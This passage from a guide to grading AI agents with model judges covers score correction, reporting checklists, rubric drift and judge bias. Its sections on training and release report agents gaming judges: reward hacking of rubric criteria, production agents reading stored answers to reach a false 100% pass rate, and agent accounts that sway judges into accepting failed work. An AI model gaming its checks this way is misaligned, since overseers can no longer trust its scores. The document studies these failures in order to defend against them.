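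An evaluator has to decide what counts as success before estimating a lead. Claude's lead over Qwen was 10.7 points by the experts' labels but 0.7 by the benchmark's rules. The lead also depended on the judge's instructions. When Wang and colleagues asked one judge whether each run had probably succeeded, Claude led by 8.3 points. When they asked it to pass only runs whose record supported success, the lead fell to 1.3. With other judges and more screenshots, the lead shrank by only 1 to 4 points. When a third version of the question allowed the judge to answer "unresolved", it gave that answer for 23% of Claude's runs and 13% of Qwen's. A pass/fail score would have counted these uncertain runs as failures, which accounts for much of the missing lead.

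### What the corrections assume

The most important assumption is that the labelled runs resemble the rest. Suppose the evaluator labels extra failures, so that people pass only 40% of the labelled runs. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity will pass 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48% of them. It now overstates the pass rate on the labelled runs by 8 points, so prediction-powered inference gives 62% − 8% = 54%, although the true rate is still 60%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity still gives 60%, which is Lee and colleagues' main argument for using it. An evaluator who knows how the extra failures entered the sample can instead weight the labelled runs, as when validating the judge, and use PPI++.

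Neither method works if the judge makes different mistakes on the labelled runs than on the runs being scored. In the rice errand, suppose the labelled runs come from a test shop where every product is in stock. They would show how well the judge reads a cart, but not how often it accepts a false report that organic rice is unavailable. A correction based on these runs would be wrong for a live shop.

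Tuning the judge on the labelled runs also breaks the assumption, and Arawjo warns that even informally changing the prompt after reading disagreements counts as tuning. If the judge changes later, the evaluator can run the new version on the same labelled runs, provided nobody used them to develop it.

The formulas above also treat runs as independent. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written instructions for a skill, compared a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 941 decisions from 50 tasks. The two disagreed on 3.6%. The study's 95% interval, calculated by resampling whole tasks, was 2.2% to 5.4%. Treating the decisions as independent would give a narrower interval of about 2.4% to 4.8%. The judge's scores also varied between passes. In one setting, its first pass matched the human completion score of 28%, but its second gave 30%.

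### What to report

Readers can't correct a judge's score using its agreement rate alone. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.83. But people had passed only 7 answers, and the judge passed 6 of those, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. If the judge passed 14% of further answers, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 12% to 25%, even if its specificity were known exactly. Readers can calculate these ranges only because the study published all four counts (correct and incorrect passes, and correct and incorrect fails).

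For the example agent, a report could state that the judge passed 62% of 1,000 runs and that the corrected success rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of 5.2 points, based on 200 human labels and PPI++. This list, which combines the checklists of Fiedler and Arawjo with the problems above, covers the rest:

- the definition of success, and whether the judge had to find evidence of it or estimate whether it was likely;
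- the judge's exact model version, prompt, settings and evidence;
- who labelled the runs, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements;
- how the evaluator chose the labelled runs, how many there were for each agent, and whether anyone used them to tune the judge;
- the four counts of human label and judge verdict for each agent, with sensitivity, specificity and their intervals;
- the number of "cannot tell" verdicts, and how they entered the score;
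- each agent's raw and corrected rates, the correction method, and the result from the human labels alone;
- for a comparison, the difference with its own interval, whether the labels covered the same tasks for both agents, and how much J differed between them;
- which sources of chance the intervals include, such as the choice of tasks, the labelled sample and repeated passes of the judge;
- any sign that the judge is too weak or treats the agents differently, with a correspondingly weaker claim.

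## Testing and maintaining the rubric once agents are tuned to it

Once a team uses a judge's scores to train an agent, pick the best candidate or send work back until it passes, the judge is grading a different kind of work from the runs people used to check its accuracy. The work that passes is more likely to be work the judge overrates.

The simplest case is an agent that retries until the judge passes its work. The example judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. On a hard task where only 10% of the agent's attempts are good, each attempt has a 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% chance of a correct pass and a 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% chance of a false pass. If the judge's errors are independent, every task eventually passes, but only a third of the passed work is good. Although the judge hasn't changed, its false-pass rate on the submitted work is 100%, because the agent submits only work that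 has passed. Correcting the 100% pass rate for the judge's original sensitivity and specificity gives (1 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 1.14, an impossible success rate of 114%.

### Drift during training

Training makes the problem worse because the agent can learn which errors the judge makes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise averages out over many runs but bias does not, so the score can rise while quality stays flat or falls.

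*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this on written answers to medical and science questions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to meet as many rubric criteria as possible, as graded by either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected.

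| Training judge | Agreement with the outside judges before training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% on both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

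The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred content that the answer never stated, or accepted answers that matched the topic but not the specific claim. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions throughout training. Narrow criteria with stated evidence therefore guard against drift as well as improve agreement.

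A stronger judge cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even with the strong judge, rubric-based grading favoured the trained model, while judges that assessed overall quality without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A coding rubric that rewards tests and never mentions needless code could plausibly affect patches similarly, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test agents.

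Several defences are available during training:

- **Grade a sample with a second judge.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the model's answers every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores by a constant, so it can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The second judge can also be wrong, so people should label some of the same work.
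- **Vary the criteria.** The same method leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same target twice.
- **Repair the rubric first.** *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric before training begins, which can complement the other defences.
- **Keep the rubric writer separate.** *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) warns that if one model writes the rubrics and does the work, rewarding both for the same result lets them adapt to each other and inflate the scores. It trains the rubric writer on verified results instead.
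- **Let scripts block a change.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes production systems that rewrote their own prompts to score higher. In one case, a 100% pass rate hid a true rate of 68% because the agents could read stored answers. Its remedy is to gate every change with deterministic checks that the judge cannot override.

### Three tests before release

Evaluators can find many of a rubric's weaknesses before any agent does by submitting work whose correct grade they already know. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes how Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, tests graders for office tasks. The paper's examples suggest three kinds of submission: empty work, plausible work with a planted defect, and correct work done in an unusual way.

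With weak checks, a blank template or an unedited original file could score more than 80%. Correct but unusual work can also score too low. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent that scheduled a meeting by a slightly different route could get zero, the same score as an agent that did nothing.

The planted defects gave the clearest result. The company had 603 model-written grading scripts, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. For 38 tasks, the team changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 scripts failed the altered version. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the total by only 0.4% to 10.7%. These graders were scripts, so the result is weak evidence of how often model judges miss such errors, but averaging can also hide an error that a model judge finds. The team recommends gates on the central facts.

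The table shows the three tests applied to the date parser. The gate consists of the two must-haves, correct week dates and old formats that still work, and the other criteria are worth 4 points.

| Submission | Correct grade | Likely cause of a wrong grade |
|---|---|---|
| Empty work: no changes, and a message that says so | Fails the gate; 1 of 4 for the honest message | The agent can earn points by doing nothing |
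| Planted defect: an otherwise good patch rejects week 53 in every year | Fails the gate; 4 of 4 | The scripts lack a date such as 2026-W53-5 |
| Unusual correct work: the patch turns 2026-W49-6 into 2026-12-05 and passes that to the existing parser | Passes the gate; 4 of 4 | A criterion or the judge expects a particular design |

The rubric as written fails the first test. An empty patch keeps the old formats working (3 points), makes no stray edits (1) and has an accurate message (1), so a plain weighted sum would give it 5 out of 10. The gate stops it from passing, but it still gets 2 of the other 4 points. Requiring a relevant change to the parser before awarding the scope point fixes this. The patch with the planted defect would score 7 out of 10 without the gate.

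Scripts decide whether a run passes the gate, so the evaluator needs to plant separate defects to test the judge. For example, the evaluator could take a good run in which the agent ran only the date tests and change the agent's closing message to say that the full suite passed. The judge should fail the closing message and nothing else.

The judge should also grade the unaltered run, in case it flags both versions. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, counts a planted defect as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and not the original. Its four judges marked at most about a third of 60 conceptual defects, such as a misstated rule, as errors. Obvious defects are easier to plant but can inflate the results, as *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) found with software design diagrams. A judge that catches ten out of ten defects could still have a true detection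 rate as low as 74%. Catching thirty out of thirty raises that lower limit to about 90%.

Naturally occurring near misses are harder to collect but more realistic. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 of them as wrong. The models could run their own tests, but they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort setting. Higher effort reduced the rate from 67% to 45% for Opus and from 78% to 51% for Haiku. But for 32 of the 55 patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Someone should decide whether such patches are wrong before using them to test a judge.

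Grading the reference solution can also reveal faults in the judging setup. Scale AI's judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the judge's evidence had left out the charts. After the team added a model that could read images, the score rose to 0.98. The judge also gave three identical copies of another output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, so each test submission needs to be graded several times.

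### What to hide from the judge

Agents can learn to write explanations that persuade the judge, so some researchers hide the agent's reasoning from it. Raghavendra and colleagues did this because earlier research found that the reasoning could sway the verdict. Shen and colleagues also withheld the messages of the agents that wrote the patches.

*Don't Read the Log* (2026) tested the effect with agents that make videos. When given the agent's account of its work, three open-weight judges accepted 78% to 90% of clips in which the requested event was visibly missing. Leading closed models resisted this influence, so the risk may be smaller with a strong judge, but many evaluators use cheaper ones.

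Judges with tools can also be swayed by suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges could inspect the agent's environment. A casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work but thought the agent might have failed still reversed about one in ten of a judge's correct verdicts.

Hiding the whole trajectory would make some criteria impossible to grade, such as the one on copied test dates. *Don't Read the Log* recommends showing the judge only the evidence needed to grade each criterion. For the date parser, only the criterion on honest reporting requires the closing message, and none requires the agent's private reasoning.

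### Judges and their own model family

A judge may also favour work by its own model or by related models, and a clear rubric does not prevent this. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned 5,685 coding tests into yes/no criteria, so the correct verdicts were known. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

self-preference = false-pass rate on the judge's own work / average false-pass rate on work by unrelated models

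The ratio, where 1 means no preference, was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right on 97% of criteria, so its false passes were rare despite the high ratio. A ratio of 20 could mean 10% against 0.5%, for example. Part of the effect may also come from a model misunderstanding a problem when it writes the code and again when it judges the code.

On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. In a test of instruction-following, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

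Hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also studied medical answers. Style may explain some of the rest. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models choose between short Python programs with authorship hidden. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clear self-preference, which disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type hints and standardised the variable names. An evaluator could make the same changes before grading correctness, but not readability.

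The preference is not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality deserved, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found only a negligible bias in GPT-4 toward its own code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that three of four AI products left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests. The effect sizes were small or negligible, and comment counts don't measure approval, but this pattern doesn't suggest leniency.

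None of these studies measured self-preference on labelled agent trajectories. The safest choice is still a judge from a different model family than any of the compared agents. If that is impossible, the evaluator can use a mixed panel, regrade a sample with an outside judge, and compare false-pass rates by model family.

### Trace2Eval's revision experiment

A rubric can also guide an agent's revisions. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi and colleagues tested this on 19 combinations of a model and the software that runs it:

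1. An agent completed the 129 tasks, and a judge built on GLM-5.3-Flash scored the results.
2. Three agents built on GLM-5.2 turned the scores and reasons into instructions for repair, and checked them.
3. The original agent revised its own work, and the judge scored it again with the same rubric.

With feedback, the agents' revisions raised scores by 10.05 points on average, with gains from 4.95 to 19.28. In a control, the agents started from the same first version but received only the original request again, and scores rose by about 4.3 points on average. Revision with feedback did better in all 19 combinations, so the feedback added about 5.8 points beyond the gain from a second attempt.

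Shi and colleagues take this as support for the rubric because its diagnoses led to better work. Some repairs are convincing even without the score. One login service that initially did not compile did so after the feedback and answered requests correctly. In the finance application with static summaries, the expense form began to update the totals.

But the same rubric guided the revisions and graded them. An agent told where it lost points should be able to regain them, whether or not its revisions help users. The unguided control does not remove this advantage. The judge also came from the same family as the models that wrote the feedback, and its grades had agreed only weakly with human grades.

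The login service shows how the problem could arise. According to the study, the user wanted an endpoint that other programs could call. The revised version also had a web login form, and its two interface grades rose from 0 to 2, which accounted for about 18 of the 51.5 points the service gained. The form may have been useful, but another evaluator could count it as an unrequested addition.

Revision also lowered the rubric scores of about 20% of tasks in the 18 combinations with published counts.

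The experiment is good evidence that rubric feedback can help an agent find and repair concrete defects, but weaker evidence that a 10-point rise in score means a proportionate improvement for users. To test the second claim, people could compare the guided and unguided revisions without knowing which was which, and a judge with a different rubric could grade both.

### Automating the judge's design

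Just as one agent can revise its work from feedback, another can revise the judge. Rosset and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the general design principles and the code for their web judge, with its roughly 2,000 lines of prompts blanked out. The agent's goal was to raise kappa on the 140 labelled runs, and the system reversed any change that increased the false-pass rate.

The agent took about a day, or 5% of the three weeks the expert needed. Its kappa levelled off around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert. The study calls this roughly 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is 79% of 0.7.

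The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened the wording for individual failures. The expert noticed that the judge was failing many runs over trivial points, such as not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit, and wrote a general rule to separate minor faults from critical ones. Rules like this produced the largest gains.

When the agent instead started from the expert's best version, it improved that version. Its most effective change was to pass the rubric scores to the step that decides the outcome. It also made the judge name the rules it had applied, and replaced a vague instruction to be reasonable with a question about whether the user would find the result useful. The size of the improvement is uncertain because kappa varied even when the prompts were identical, and the agent worked on the same runs that were used to measure its success.

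The experiment supports having a person decide what counts as success and an agent tune the details. The tuning needs labelled runs that the agent cannot see. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* has a model revise a rubric against labelled runs, chooses the version that agrees best with the labels on a second set, and freezes it. *SkillCoach* (2026) similarly tests each proposed revision on held-out runs and keeps the best accepted version, which may not be the latest.

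### A maintenance routine

1. **Version the rubric and the judge model together.** One version number should cover the rubric, the prompts, the exact model and its settings. *trajectory-judge* (2026) records a hash of every prompt, a short code that changes if the text does. It also stores every raw verdict, and an automatic check rebuilds the results and reports an error if they differ.

2. **Rerun the release tests before adopting a new version.** The old and new versions should grade the same empty, defective and unusual submissions, along with the same held-out labelled runs. The evaluator should compare error rates as well as kappa. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.4 for both writing and applying the rubrics, kappa for process scores barely moved, from 0.61 to 0.57. But the false-pass rate rose from 3% to 26%.

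3. **Re-label a sample after any change.** If only the judge has changed, people should add some new labels to the existing ones, which repeated use gradually turns into tuning data. If a criterion has a new meaning, they need to label it again. If the agent has changed, and especially if it has trained on the judge's scores, they need to label its new runs.

4. **Retire criteria that every agent meets.** *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents with rubrics, drops criteria that nearly every run passes because they give no signal. It keeps those that every run fails, since an agent could still improve on them. Before retiring a criterion, the evaluator should submit work that violates it, because the judge may simply be passing everyone. A cheap script for an essential requirement can stay as a gate with no points. If every agent keeps the date parser's old formats working, for example,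 those 3 points no longer separate the agents, but a later agent could still break the formats. Removing the points changes the scale, so the evaluator should regrade earlier runs before comparing them with new ones.
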